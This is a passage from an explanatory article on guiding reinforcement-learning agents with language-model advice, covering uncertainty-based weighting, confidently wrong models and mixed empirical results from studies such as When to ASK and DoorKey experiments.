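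A confidently wrong model is more dangerous. Suppose BERT gives a wrong action a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four 0.01. The scaled entropy is 0.14, so the model's probabilities get 86% of the weight. Even if the agent has learned to choose the right action every time, the combined system chooses it only 15% of the time. The weight depends only on the model's uncertainty, so further training doesn't help unless the program also reduces the model's weight over time.

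Other results are mixed. The earlier system, from *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024), earned 45% more reward over training with entropy-based weights than with a fixed schedule, but the model became more overconfident in a smaller, simpler room. *When to ASK* (2026) used uncertainty to decide when a PPO agent got help from a language model, and the help didn't consistently improve performance. On an eight-by-eight map, plain PPO earned 0.79 on average. Most of the language models made no clear difference, and one with 3 billion parameters lowered the average to 0.71. The language models scored close to zero when acting alone on the test maps, and choosing when to ask them couldn't make their answers useful.

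### When the advice is useless

Protection from bad advice can at best leave the agent as well off as it would have been without a plan. In Wang and colleagues' larger DoorKey room, agents without a plan rarely succeeded even with 3,000 episodes. If a useless plan loses its influence after 500 episodes, the agent has 2,500 left to solve the same problem, and it may explore less and start from wrong estimates. Most of these methods also need the task's own reward to detect bad advice, and the agent has trouble finding that reward.

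Reducing a plan's weight doesn't repair the plan. Efthymiadis and colleagues' agents could correct a plan because they recorded which flag they had failed to find. A single weight that falls to zero doesn't show which part of the plan failed. The state-by-state weights that Hu and colleagues trained are more informative, because a negative weight marks a state where the guidance misled the agent, but someone still has to work out what the agent should do there instead.
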